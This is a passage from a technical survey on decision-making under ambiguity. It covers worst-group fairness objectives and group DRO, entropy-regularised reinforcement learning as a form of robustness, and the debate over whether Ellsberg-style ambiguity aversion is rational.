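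Halpern and Leung make regret respond to data by multiplying the expected regret under each distribution by a weight. The weight is the likelihood of the data under that distribution, divided by the highest likelihood under any distribution in the set. In the weather example, let t take any value from 0 to 1. Without data, the highest expected regrets per state are 4 for A and 1 for B. After condition 3 occurs in 2 of 20 cases, A's highest weighted regret is 0.48, at t of about 0.14, and B's is still 1, so the rule now chooses A. With more data from a stable source, the weights concentrate on the true frequencies and the rule approaches expected utility.

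Halpern and Leung stress that likelihood weights are appropriate only if the process generating the observations stays the same. A developer who expects more fog after deployment has no reason to discount a high frequency of condition 3 just because the training data make it unlikely.

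## Is protecting the worst-off group the same as preparing for an unknown test distribution?

A developer who trains against the worst group may be unsure which groups the model will be used on, or may think that the worst-off people should come first. Both motives lead to the same objective if the developer knows nothing about the future mixture of groups. If the developer knows something about it, the two motives can lead to different models.

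### One formula for two aims

Suppose the data fall into m groups and R<sub>g</sub>(θ) is the model's expected loss on group g. If future data give group g the weight q<sub>g</sub>, the worst case over all mixtures is, as before, the loss of the worst group:

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g R_g(\theta)=\max_{g} R_g(\theta)$$

The identity holds for each model, so minimising either side gives the same choice. The left side describes a developer who faces an unknown mixture, and the right side describes one who gives priority to the worst-off group.

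The identity holds only if every mixture of the groups is possible. In the weather table, a developer who is sure that condition 3 never exceeds 30% of cases chooses B, while protecting the worst-off group still means choosing C.

### Rawls and Harsanyi

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society in an "original position", without knowing their place in it. He argued that they would follow maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. This argument supports his *difference principle*, which puts the welfare of the worst-off group first.

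The economist John Harsanyi had already used a similar thought experiment, but he gave each person an equal chance of being anyone and had them maximise expected utility. This gives a utilitarian rule that ranks societies by average utility. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*, Harsanyi (1975) argued that Rawls's theory would force us to discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who is fortunate, for example in wealth, health or talent. He also thought that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Rawls objected that utilitarianism lets gains to many people outweigh serious losses to a few.

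Suppose the three conditions in the table are regions with 60%, 30% and 10% of users, and these shares are known exactly. Someone with an equal chance of being any user expects a loss of 2.1 under A, 2.7 under B and 5.0 under C, and so chooses A. If harm is the square of the loss, the expected harms are 9.9, 8.7 and 25, and the choice is B. Averaging can therefore favour badly served users to some extent. But if harm is a power of the loss, C is the best choice only when the power exceeds about 12.6.

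The thought experiment treats each possible identity as a state, so priority for the worst-off looks like caution about unknown states. According to Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi assigns equal probabilities to express an ideal of impersonality. If that is right, their dispute is about morality, not about how to apply decision theory. The developer, however, knows the shares, so ambiguity aversion gives no reason to choose C, and the choice needs a moral argument.

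### Three ways to tell the aims apart

If developers learn that future cases will have the same group shares as the training data, one who was moved only by uncertainty goes back to the average and chooses A, while one who gives absolute priority to the worst-off group still chooses C.

If every user drives in all three regions, spending 60%, 30% and 10% of their time in them, then no user is worse off than another, and the case for protecting a worst-off group disappears. These proportions may still change, so the case based on uncertainty remains.

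A developer moved by fairness has to judge whether a loss of 5 is as bad for someone in region 1 as for someone in region 3. A developer moved by uncertainty also compares losses across groups, but only as costs on one scale, such as the company's repair bills, and doesn't need to compare how bad they are for different people.

Rawls's maximin rule requires levels of loss to be comparable across groups, while Harsanyi's averaging rule requires changes in loss to be comparable. Squaring every loss leaves the maximin choice at C, because it does not change who is worse off, but it moves the average choice from A to B. Adding 10 to every predictor's loss in region 1, as the label errors did earlier, moves the maximin choice from C to A but leaves the average choice at A. Unequal noise across groups is a problem for maximin because a group's high loss may then be a poor measure of how well the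 model serves it.

### When nine people in ten do worse

With known shares, the cost of each switch is easy to count for ten users.

| Switch | Nine users in regions 1 and 2 | One user in region 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | Total loss rises by 9 | Loss falls by 3 |
| B to C | Total loss rises by 24 | Loss falls by 1 |

The switch from A to B has a reasonable defence, since nine people's losses each rise by 1 so that another person's loss can fall from 9 to 6. The switch from B to C is much harder to defend. Nine people's losses rise by 2 or 3 each to reduce one person's loss by 1, when that loss was already only twice the next highest. This would be defensible if something important happened between 5 and 6, such as the camera starting to miss pedestrians. But then the loss function is a poor measure of harm, and the developer should correct it. Rawls proposed the difference principle for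 the basic institutions of a society, so he might not have applied it to a single product.

*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example with benefits instead of losses. One model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Maximin selects the equal model, although four people do better under the other and the fifth loses less than 3%. Heidari and colleagues consider the unequal model more desirable. They measure fairness by the expected utility of a randomly chosen, risk-averse person, with utility b<sup>α</sup> for a benefit b and α between 0 and 1. Their wider family of measures includes negative values of α, with utility −b<sup>α</sup>, and approaches maximin as α goes to minus infinity. In this example, the equal model scores higher only if α is below about −64.

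### Group DRO

The best-known worst-group experiments, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), used the image classifier ResNet50 and the language model BERT. They grouped examples by label and by an attribute that usually, but not always, went with that label. *Waterbirds* shows birds against backgrounds of land or water, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In *CelebA* the task is to recognise hair colour, and 1,387 of the 162,770 faces are of blond men. In *MultiNLI* the task is to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and negation words are common in contradictions.

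At first, worst-group training made little difference on two of the three datasets. On CelebA, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. Both models fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the average loss and the worst-group loss were both close to zero, and the two objectives barely differed. The models failed on rare groups only when tested on new cases. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, the models no longer fitted the training data perfectly, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ERM.

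The next table gives results after a wider search over settings. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. Equal weighting means training as though the groups were equally common.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal weighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0, 63.7 | 95.1, 88.0 | 93.5, 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9, 47.8 | 92.9, 83.3 | 92.9, 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8, 66.4 | 81.2, 64.8 | 81.4, 77.7 |

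Some of the gain came from adding C/√n<sub>g</sub> to each group's training loss, where n<sub>g</sub> is the number of cases in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. Small groups are easier to overfit, so their training loss tends to be further below their true loss. With the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

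The paper describes its ambiguity set as the set of possible test distributions and mentions equity only as one of the reasons to care about rare groups. That fits Waterbirds, where the groups are not people. If a developer who cared only about performance on the test distribution knew that the test mixture matched the training mixture, they would go back to ERM, which has the highest average accuracy on all three datasets.

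### Groups that nobody has labelled

Developers often don't know who belongs to which group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, assume only that no group's share of the population is below some α. No case is more than 1/α times as likely in a group with share α as in the whole population, so the group's χ² divergence from the population is at most 1/α − 1. Hashimoto and colleagues use a χ² ball of radius (1/α − 1)², which is also large enough when α is less than half. The worst-case loss over such a ball is an upper bound on every group's loss. If the minimum share is 0.1, a radius of 9 is enough, and a developer who knows only that minimum chooses C.

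The ball protects whichever cases have high losses. These need not form a social group and may include mislabelled cases. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could create a high-loss group that looks like a minority, and consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions.

Their main concern is what happens when users leave. In each round, the higher a group's loss, the smaller the proportion of its users who stay, and a fixed number of new users arrive. The developer then retrains on the remaining users. Suppose the chance of leaving is a tenth of the group's loss, and newcomers arrive from the three regions in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. Under predictor A, the regions' shares settle at 79%, 20% and 1.5%. The average loss among remaining users falls from 2.1 to 1.3, so A appears to improve while most of region 3's users leave.

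The two aims also differ when a developer foresees these departures. A developer who cares only about the future mixture has less reason to prepare for region 3, because fewer cases will come from it, while one who cares about the people there has more reason. Rawls thought that the difference principle was stable over time because minorities would consent to it and try to maintain it. Hashimoto and colleagues present their method as a direct application of his theory.

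In a simulation with two groups, ERM was initially about as accurate for the minority as for the majority, but on most runs its accuracy for the minority fell quickly after about 300 rounds. The DRO model's accuracy stayed at about 0.8. In the other experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues tested autocompletion for tweets in African-American and Standard American English. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets with different proportions of the two dialects, then had 1,000 paid participants copy out tweets using the models. They used the participants' answers about satisfaction and willingness to continue to simulate how the user groups would change. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.7 with ERM and 4.0 with DRO, and retention was 0.7 with ERM and 0.85 with DRO. The majority's figures were slightly lower with DRO. Participants were assigned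 tweets in a dialect whether or not they used it themselves, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about real minority users.

The same experiment illustrates how hard it is to compare losses between people. Under DRO, satisfaction was higher for the minority dialect than for the majority one. Participants' comments suggested that they valued having slang completed more than having common words completed, a preference the training loss did not reflect.

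Hashimoto and colleagues accept that their approach inherits the objections to Rawls. They list its extreme risk aversion and its focus on an abstract worst-off group instead of individuals or actual demographic groups. They also mention Harsanyi's alternative, utilitarianism with diminishing returns, but take no side in the debate.

### Between the average and the maximum

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, call a predictor perfectly fair if every group has the same average loss. C is perfectly fair, but so is a predictor with a loss of 8 in every region, which is worse for everyone than B. They therefore score a predictor by the average of the group losses plus a measure of how far the losses deviate from that average. A *fairness risk measure* is a coherent, law-invariant risk measure of the group losses that satisfies a technical continuity condition and exceeds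 the average whenever the losses differ. It is monotone, so it ranks B ahead of the predictor with a loss of 8 everywhere.

Law invariance is a limitation in a model of ambiguity, but it is a reasonable requirement of impartiality when applied to groups of people. It means that swapping the losses of two equally large groups does not change the score.

Williamson and Menon's main example is CVaR over the group losses, which moves from the average group loss to the worst group's loss as the tail fraction shrinks. They identify the worst-group end with Rawls and the average end, with equally weighted groups, with Harsanyi. But when groups differ in size, weighting them equally does not give an equal chance of being each person. With equal weights for the three regions, the average losses are 4.0 for A, 3.7 for B and 5.0 for C, so B is best. With each user counted equally, A is best.

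Williamson and Menon tested CVaR on a synthetic dataset and on census data with gender as the group. As they shrank the tail, both accuracy and the fairness gap between the groups fell. They judged the trade-off reasonable compared with two other methods. An appendix has more results, including some for a sensitive feature that is real-valued rather than categorical.

### Worst-group objectives in 2025 and 2026

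Recent work uses both justifications. The 2025 method that puts a ball around each group's empirical distribution is justified by uncertainty, since the data may misrepresent a small group. *Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) gives mainly a fairness justification. It combines the losses of subgroups within each class using measures that penalise losses above the average or in the tail, and it also describes the resulting classifier as robust.

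*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) also appeals to fairness. One of its measures adds to the average loss a weighted term for how far losses rise above the average. If the term averages the excesses, the measure at full weight is 2.79 for A, 3.12 for B and 5 for C, which favors A. If the term is instead the square root of the average squared excess, the values are 4.28, 3.76 and 5, which favors B. Neither version selects C, the maximin choice.

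Preference learning raises the same question, because developers train language models on comparisons made by people who disagree. Suppose that nine annotators in ten prefer response X to a standard reply with probability 0.7, and the tenth with probability 0.1. All of them prefer response Y to the standard reply with probability 0.6. X has the higher average, 0.64, but Y is better for the annotator worst served by X.

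Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, replace the average preference with a convex risk measure, which can apply to prompts, sampled responses, groups such as annotators, or the rival responses against which the model competes. Their motivation mixes the two aims. They object to training for a "fictitious average human" and cite vulnerable users whom chatbots have harmed, but they also describe their method as a way to use uncertainty in preference data. Their main analysis applies the risk measure only to the rival responses, which gives no direct priority to annotators whom the model serves badly. They report better safety scores with no significant loss in how often people prefer the model's responses.

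Even with a risk measure over annotators, the problem of comparing people remains. A preference probability measures how often someone prefers a response, not how much it matters to them. One person may reject a reply because it is dangerous and another because they dislike its tone, yet both may prefer it with probability 0.1. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off user has to tell these cases apart, but one who only wants a high rate of preferred responses among an unknown mix of future users does not.

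## Is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning a form of robustness?

Many reinforcement learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for choosing actions at random, and researchers often credit this bonus with making agents robust. It does make them robust to errors in the rewards, because maximising reward plus the bonus is equivalent to maximising the worst-case reward over a set of reward functions. But the theory gives only a lower bound on worst-case performance when the environment's behaviour changes, and the bonus can make the worst results much worse in environments with random outcomes.

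### Policies and the entropy bonus

At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. The environment's *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given s and a. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. Standard training looks for a policy that maximises expected total reward. If the agent can observe the whole state, at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

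Maximum entropy reinforcement learning instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha H\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big],\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

The entropy H is zero for a policy that always takes the same action and highest for one that gives every action the same probability. The coefficient α sets the size of the entropy bonus and is unrelated to the tail fraction in CVaR. With a single state, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e<sup>r(a)/α</sup>. If two actions have rewards 1 and 0 and α = 1, the agent chooses them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, whereas an agent without the bonus always chooses the first.

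### The bonus as a worst case over rewards

Suppose an adversary sees the policy and replaces the rewards r with new rewards r̃, subject to

$$\sum_a e^{(r(a)-\tilde r(a))/\alpha}\le 1$$

1. Write w(a) for each term of the sum. Then r̃(a) = r(a) − α log w(a), and the w(a) sum to at most 1.
2. The agent's expected reward is Σπ(a)r(a) − α Σπ(a) log w(a).
3. Because a KL divergence is never negative, Σπ(a) log w(a) is at most Σπ(a) log π(a), with equality when w = π.
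4. The lowest expected reward is therefore Σπ(a)r(a) + αH(π), which the adversary reaches with r̃(a) = r(a) − α log π(a).

In the example, the adversary's rewards are 1 − log 0.73 and 0 − log 0.27, which both equal 1.31, so the agent cannot gain by changing its policy. If the agent always chose the first action, the adversary could leave that action's reward at 1 and raise the other without limit, so the agent would get only 1. Randomising is a hedge here, as in Ellsberg's example, because the adversary fixes the rewards before the agent draws an action.

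Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove the result for problems with many steps, extending the game behind Grünwald and Dawid's robust forecasts. Their adversary has one budget for the whole episode and can concentrate it on the states the agent visits most, so the set of rewards depends on the policy. If the constraint above applies separately in every state, the set is the same for all policies and the worst case does not change. The objective is then a form of maxmin expected utility in which the unknown state of the world is the reward function.

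An agent can have reason to randomise even if it isn't guarding against a worst case. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, consider an agent that keeps trying until it completes an unknown task. Suppose a key is behind door 1 with probability 0.8 and behind door 2 with probability 0.2, and a robot forgets each failed attempt. It needs the fewest attempts on average, 1.8, if it chooses the doors with probabilities proportional to √0.8 and √0.2, or two-thirds and one-third. Entropy-regularised training gives the same policy if each door's reward is half the logarithm of its probability. The robot has an ordinary prior and no aversion to ambiguity. It randomises only because it can't remember which door it tried. With a memory, it would try door 1 first and need 1.2 attempts on average.

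### Which rewards the adversary can choose

Both of the adversary's rewards in the example are higher than the original ones. This always happens, since no term in the constraint can exceed 1. A set that contains only increases, and not even the original rewards, is an odd description of robustness. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, correct this by replacing the bonus with a penalty, α times the KL divergence from a reference policy π₀. If π₀ is uniform, the penalty differs from the bonus by a constant, so training gives the same policy. The constraint becomes

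$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{(r(a)-\tilde r(a))/\alpha}\le 1$$

The adversary can now lower some rewards if it raises others. In the example, it lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62, which makes both rewards 0.62.

Brekelmans and colleagues extend the argument to other convex penalties. In one of their experiments, an agent in a grid world gets a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the pill, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for stepping towards it and raises the reward for stepping towards the water. They also note that Esther Derman and co-authors (2021) associate the KL penalty with a smaller set of a different shape. The training objective therefore doesn't determine which set the agent is robust to.

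It doesn't determine the size of the set either. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gives the adversary an explicit budget ε, which amounts to letting it lower every reward by a further ε. The guaranteed reward falls by ε for every policy, so the best policy is the same whatever the budget. In the example, a budget of 0.62 is just enough for the adversary to cut the first reward from 1 to 0 without changing the second. A developer can claim protection against that change, but the guaranteed reward is then zero.

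For a given budget, the set grows with α. When α is close to zero, no reward can fall by more than ε. When α is very large, only the average fall is limited, so the adversary can concentrate a large cut on one action. More regularisation therefore protects against more kinds of error, but lowers the expected reward if the original rewards are right.

Many rewards in these sets differ in ways that cannot affect behaviour. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor, changes every policy's return by the same amount. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep one representative of each group of equivalent rewards and prove that this leaves the worst-case value unchanged. They report higher returns than other robust methods and smaller losses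 when the rewards change. Since the worst-case value is the same, these gains presumably come from easier optimisation.

### When the environment changes

Eysenbach and Levine's second result concerns changes in the dynamics. Let R be the total reward, which must be positive, and let p be the distribution of outcomes under the training dynamics and p̃ the distribution after the change. Reweighting the outcomes and using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms gives

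$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[R]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log R]-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p)$$

A change in the dynamics therefore costs the agent no more than a certain reduction in its log reward, and the duality for rewards then limits that reduction. The argument applies only if the agent trains on a different, *pessimistic* reward. For an episode of T steps it is

$$\bar r=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+H(s'|s,a)$$

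The second term is the entropy of the next state, which is hard to estimate but can be dropped if the noise is the same everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine stress that an agent is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

Eysenbach and Levine's lower bound omits the adversary's budget, and as printed it can fail. Suppose the agent takes one step, its reward is always 1, and it picks each of two actions with equal probability. Each action leads to two equally likely states. The bound is exp(log 2 + log 2) = 4, but the agent earns only 1, or 1.69 including the entropy bonus, even if the adversary changes nothing. Their formula gives a budget of log 4 here, and subtracting it in the exponent lowers the bound to 1, which is correct.

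Ashlag and colleagues subtract the budget. They also replace the entropy of the policy with the entropy of d, the share of time the agent spends in each of S states:

$$\min_{\tilde P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}[r]\ \ge\ \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_P[\log r]-\alpha\big(\log S-H(d)\big)-\varepsilon\Big)$$

The minimum is over dynamics that do not shift the agent's time between states too much. For example, suppose there are two states, every reward is 1, α = 1 and ε = 0.1. Every policy then earns 1 under any dynamics, but the bound is 0.90 for a policy that divides its time equally between the states and 0.63 for one that spends 90% of its time in one state.

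This example contains the main idea of a theorem by Ashlag and colleagues. Suppose that some regulariser Ω(π, P), which depends only on the policy and the training dynamics P, made the regularised objective equal to a worst case over dynamics for every reward function:

$$\min_{\tilde P\in\tilde{\mathcal P}}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{P}[r]+\Omega(\pi,P)$$

If the reward is a constant c, the left side is c and the right side is c + Ω, so Ω must be zero. Therefore no entropy bonus, on actions or states, can represent a worst case over dynamics. This argument does not apply to the exact result for rewards, because there the adversary can change a constant reward. Derman and co-authors' regulariser for changed dynamics depends on the expected future reward from each state, which is the kind of information the theorem requires.

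### The sign of the exponential

A KL penalty on an agent's policy looks much like the KL penalty in multiplier preferences, and both have a log-exponential solution. However, under multiplier preferences nature moves away from the reference distribution to lower the reward, whereas in KL-regularised control the agent moves away from it to raise the reward. The table applies both formulas to a reward that is 1 or 0 with equal probability under the reference distribution, with a penalty weight of 1.

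| | Who pays the penalty | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier preferences | Nature | −λ log 𝔼<sub>P</sub>[e<sup>−R/λ</sup>] | 0.38 |
| Average reward | – | 𝔼<sub>P</sub>[R] | 0.50 |
| KL-regularised control | The agent | α log 𝔼<sub>π₀</sub>[e<sup>R/α</sup>] | 0.62 |

The value of 0.62 is reasonable if the agent controls which reward it gets, because it can choose the better action more often. It is too optimistic if the reward depends on a coin toss, since an agent that used it would prefer the toss to a sure reward of 0.6. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) warn about this problem when control is treated as probabilistic inference, which maximises 𝔼[e<sup>R</sup>] and so favours variance. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning avoids the problem by applying the penalty only to the agent's actions. It takes the plain average over chance events, so it values the toss at 0.5 and is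 neutral towards risk.

That neutrality gives no protection against rare bad outcomes, and the bonus can expose the agent to them. Ashlag and colleagues prove that for any α above zero, the bonus can lower the CVaR of the return by any amount. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives −100 with probability 0.1 and 12.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.98. Without a bonus, the agent always chooses the first action. With α = 1, it chooses the second 49.5% of the time because the averages are so close, and its average reward over the worst tenth of outcomes falls from 1 to −49.

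### Risk-sensitive control

Control theorists use the pessimistic sign in *risk-sensitive control*, which the engineer David Jacobson studied in the 1970s. The controller minimises λ log 𝔼[e<sup>cost/λ</sup>]. This is the criterion of Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, with cost as the loss.

Suppose a system is 3 units from its target. A controller applies a correction u, and then noise w with mean 0 and variance 1 shifts the system. The cost is u² + (3 + u + w)². A controller that minimises expected cost chooses u = −1.5. With λ = 4, the risk-sensitive criterion doubles the weight on the squared remaining distance, (3 + u)², and the controller chooses u = −2. An agent with an entropy bonus and α = 1 chooses −1.5 on average, but its choices vary randomly with variance 0.25.

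| Controller | Correction | Expected cost, noise mean 0 | Expected cost, noise mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Entropy bonus | −1.5 on average | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Risk-sensitive | −2 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

The risk-sensitive controller does better than the ordinary one when the noise pushes the system away from the target. The entropy bonus adds 0.5 to the cost whatever the noise, because randomising cannot help when the cost is convex in the action. Randomising can help when there are several ways to succeed and a change might block one of them.

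### What the experiments support

Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the worst displacement of the hole. When the displacement was small, the robot succeeded almost every time, whether or not it was trained with the entropy bonus. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the robot trained with the bonus succeeded, and at larger displacements both failed. The robot trained with the bonus had learned many routes to the hole, while the standard robot always took the same one. In another task they moved a puck 20 steps into the episode, and only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient coped with larger disturbances. When they changed the masses of simulated robots, a large coefficient did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness. They conclude that robustness requires relatively large coefficients.

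Ashlag and colleagues compared bonuses on policy entropy and state entropy, using the largest coefficients that reduced ordinary performance by less than 5%. Agents with a state-entropy bonus reached the goal much more often when a large wall blocked part of a grid, but policy entropy was slightly better when small obstacles were scattered everywhere. The state-entropy agents also had some policy entropy, so the comparison does not fully separate their effects. State entropy is also harder to estimate, and with only four trial runs per estimate its advantage was no longer clear, although ordinary performance looked the same.

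Neither lower bound explains why the agents succeed when a wall is added. Both sets limit the ratio of old to new probabilities. This ratio is infinite if the wall cuts off a state that the agents used to visit, so no finite budget covers the change. The agents seem to succeed because some of their routes avoid the wall, which depends on the layout of the task.

Safety near hazards is a separate claim because it concerns avoiding failure, not earning reward. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, combine the entropy bonus with penalties for failure. An agent that must avoid failure has fewer actions to choose from near a cliff, so it can collect less entropy there. As α rises, the agent's most likely path moves further from the edge and takes longer to reach the target. Massiani and colleagues prove that large enough penalties approximate a strict ban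 on failure as closely as desired. Only experiments support their claim that such paths withstand more action noise than the agent met in training.

The case for the entropy bonus is therefore strongest when the reward is unreliable, as it may be when learned from people's ratings, and its errors fall within the set the bonus protects against. For changed dynamics, the evidence is a lower bound on worst-case performance, which requires a different reward, and encouraging experiments on tasks with several routes to success. To guard against the true worst case over dynamics, a developer has to specify a set of dynamics and optimise against it, usually assuming that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state (a *rectangular* set).

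## Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Many people prefer known odds to unknown odds, but decision theorists disagree about whether a reasonable person would keep this preference after thinking it through. The main objection is that when decisions come in stages, an ambiguity-averse agent can make a plan, learn something, and then want to abandon the plan. Assuming a rectangular set of priors, as designers of robust controllers do, prevents this but can also remove the preference that the theory was meant to explain.

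### The sure-thing principle

In Ellsberg's companion to the two-urn example, one urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose a bet pays $90 if the drawn ball has a winning colour, and utility is linear in money. Since there are 90 balls, the worst-case value of a bet in dollars is the smallest number of winning balls the urn could hold.

| Bet | Winning balls | Worst-case value |
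|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | $30 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | $30 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | $60 |

A maxmin agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefers a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. Ellsberg thought a reasonable person might choose this way. The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added to both. By Savage's sure-thing principle, this shared outcome should not matter, so someone who prefers red to black should also prefer red or yellow to black or yellow.

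Defenders of the sure-thing principle consider each possible draw separately. If the ball is yellow, the combined bets pay the same. If it is not, they are just bets on red and on black, and the agent has already said which of those is better. Defenders of Ellsberg's choices answer that yellow matters before the draw, because the black and yellow balls always total 60, so an urn with fewer black balls has more yellow ones.

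### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa replied to Ellsberg with a coin toss. Consider two packages:

- Package 1 is a bet on red if the coin lands heads, and on black or yellow if it lands tails.
- Package 2 is a bet on black if the coin lands heads, and on red or yellow if it lands tails.

Ellsberg's agent prefers the bet in package 1 whichever way the coin lands. But the packages are equally good, because each gives an even chance of $90 whatever the color of the ball. If the ball is red, package 1 wins on heads and package 2 wins on tails. If it is black, the reverse holds, and if it is yellow, both packages win on tails.

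A maxmin agent can reply that both packages are worth $45 before the toss. The agent can prefer each part of package 1 without preferring the whole, because the two bets in package 2 hedge each other. This reply holds only until the coin lands. After heads, the holder of package 2 has a bet on black, worth $0, and would pay up to $30 to exchange it for a bet on red. After tails, the holder would pay up to $30 to exchange a bet on red or yellow for a bet on black or yellow. Someone who charges $10 for the exchange can therefore collect it either way, and the agent ends up with the same even chance of winning as before, minus $10.

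### A plan that the agent abandons

News about the urn itself can have the same effect. Suppose someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins $90. If not, the agent chooses red or black and wins $90 if the colour is right. The agent plans to choose black, because that plan is a bet on black or yellow, worth $60 in advance, while planning to choose red is a bet on red or yellow, worth $30.

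The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. If the urn holds n black balls, the chance of red is 30/(30 + n). Since n can range from 0 to 60, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red is now worth $30 and black $0, so the agent switches to red. The agent had preferred black only because it was combined with yellow, which is now ruled out.

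Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must accept absurd behaviour in problems like this. *Economics and Philosophy* published the paper in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, together with several replies. The paper's examples also apply to this urn.

An agent who does not foresee the switch can end up worse off. Suppose the agent can either take the bet on red or yellow now, or pay $1 to hear the news and then choose a colour. The agent expects to choose black, so it values the second option at $59 and pays. If the ball is not yellow, the agent switches to red. It then has the same bet on red or yellow that it could have taken for free, and is $1 worse off whatever the ball.

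An agent who does foresee the switch will avoid the news. Without the news, the agent bets on black or yellow, which is worth $60. After hearing it, the agent would switch to red, which is worth only $30 in advance. The agent would therefore pay up to $30 not to hear the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who refused free data in this way should be embarrassed.

An agent who keeps to the plan has a different problem, because the agent's choices can depend on sunk costs, which economics students learn early to ignore. Suppose that yellow now pays nothing unless the agent spends some money beforehand. If the cost is $27, the best plan is to spend it and bet on black, which is worth $33, compared with $30 for saving the money and betting on red. If the cost is $36, the best plan is to save the money and bet on red. Once the agent hears that the ball is not yellow, any money spent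 is gone and the choice between red and black is the same in both cases. Yet the agent chooses black in the first case and red in the second.

### Information and commitment

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these results follow from a trade-off already known to decision theorists. The sure-thing principle is equivalent to the combination of *consequentialism* and *dynamic consistency*. Consequentialism means that preferences at any point depend only on what can still happen. Dynamic consistency means that the agent still wants to carry out the original plan. Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle, so an agent who makes them must violate at least one of these properties. Siniscalchi agrees that failing to foresee the switch is irrational, but he defends the agent who foresees it and avoids the news.

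In his view, this agent would pay to refuse the news because refusing it commits the agent to black, not because the agent dislikes information. Information would never harm an agent who could commit to any plan, since one possible plan is to ignore it. Suppose that without the news the agent can bet only on black or on red or yellow, and with the news the agent wins if the ball is yellow and otherwise chooses a colour. An agent who can commit to black values the news at $30, because it raises the value of the best plan from $30 to $60. An agent who cannot commit will choose red, so the news is worth nothing to that agent.

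This answers the charge about information, but does not explain why a rational person should need protection from their own later choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein contrast the agent with a smoker who throws away cigarettes. The smoker's craving does not respond to argument, but the agent is free to change a set of priors, because it is a way of thinking. Siniscalchi replies that theorists should study only preferences that people keep after reflection. By that standard, an agent who has thought about the switch and still prefers red has no reason to be embarrassed.

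Both papers count a choice as rational, roughly, if the person does not regret it after someone explains its consequences, a test that Al-Najjar and Weinstein take from Gilboa and Schmeidler. By this test, whether ambiguity aversion is rational depends in large part on what people do when they see that they would pay $30 to avoid free news. We cannot learn that from axioms, and Siniscalchi suggests that experiments on decisions in stages may be more useful than further abstract argument.

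Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect the preference to fade. People who offer bets often know more than those who accept them, as with sellers of used cars, so caution is usually sensible. They argue that people carry this habit into the laboratory, where nobody is manipulating the urn. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that most subjects, in several countries and age groups, are making this mistake. But a common choice can still be a mistake, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein say of sunk costs.

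### Beliefs that depend on a lost prize

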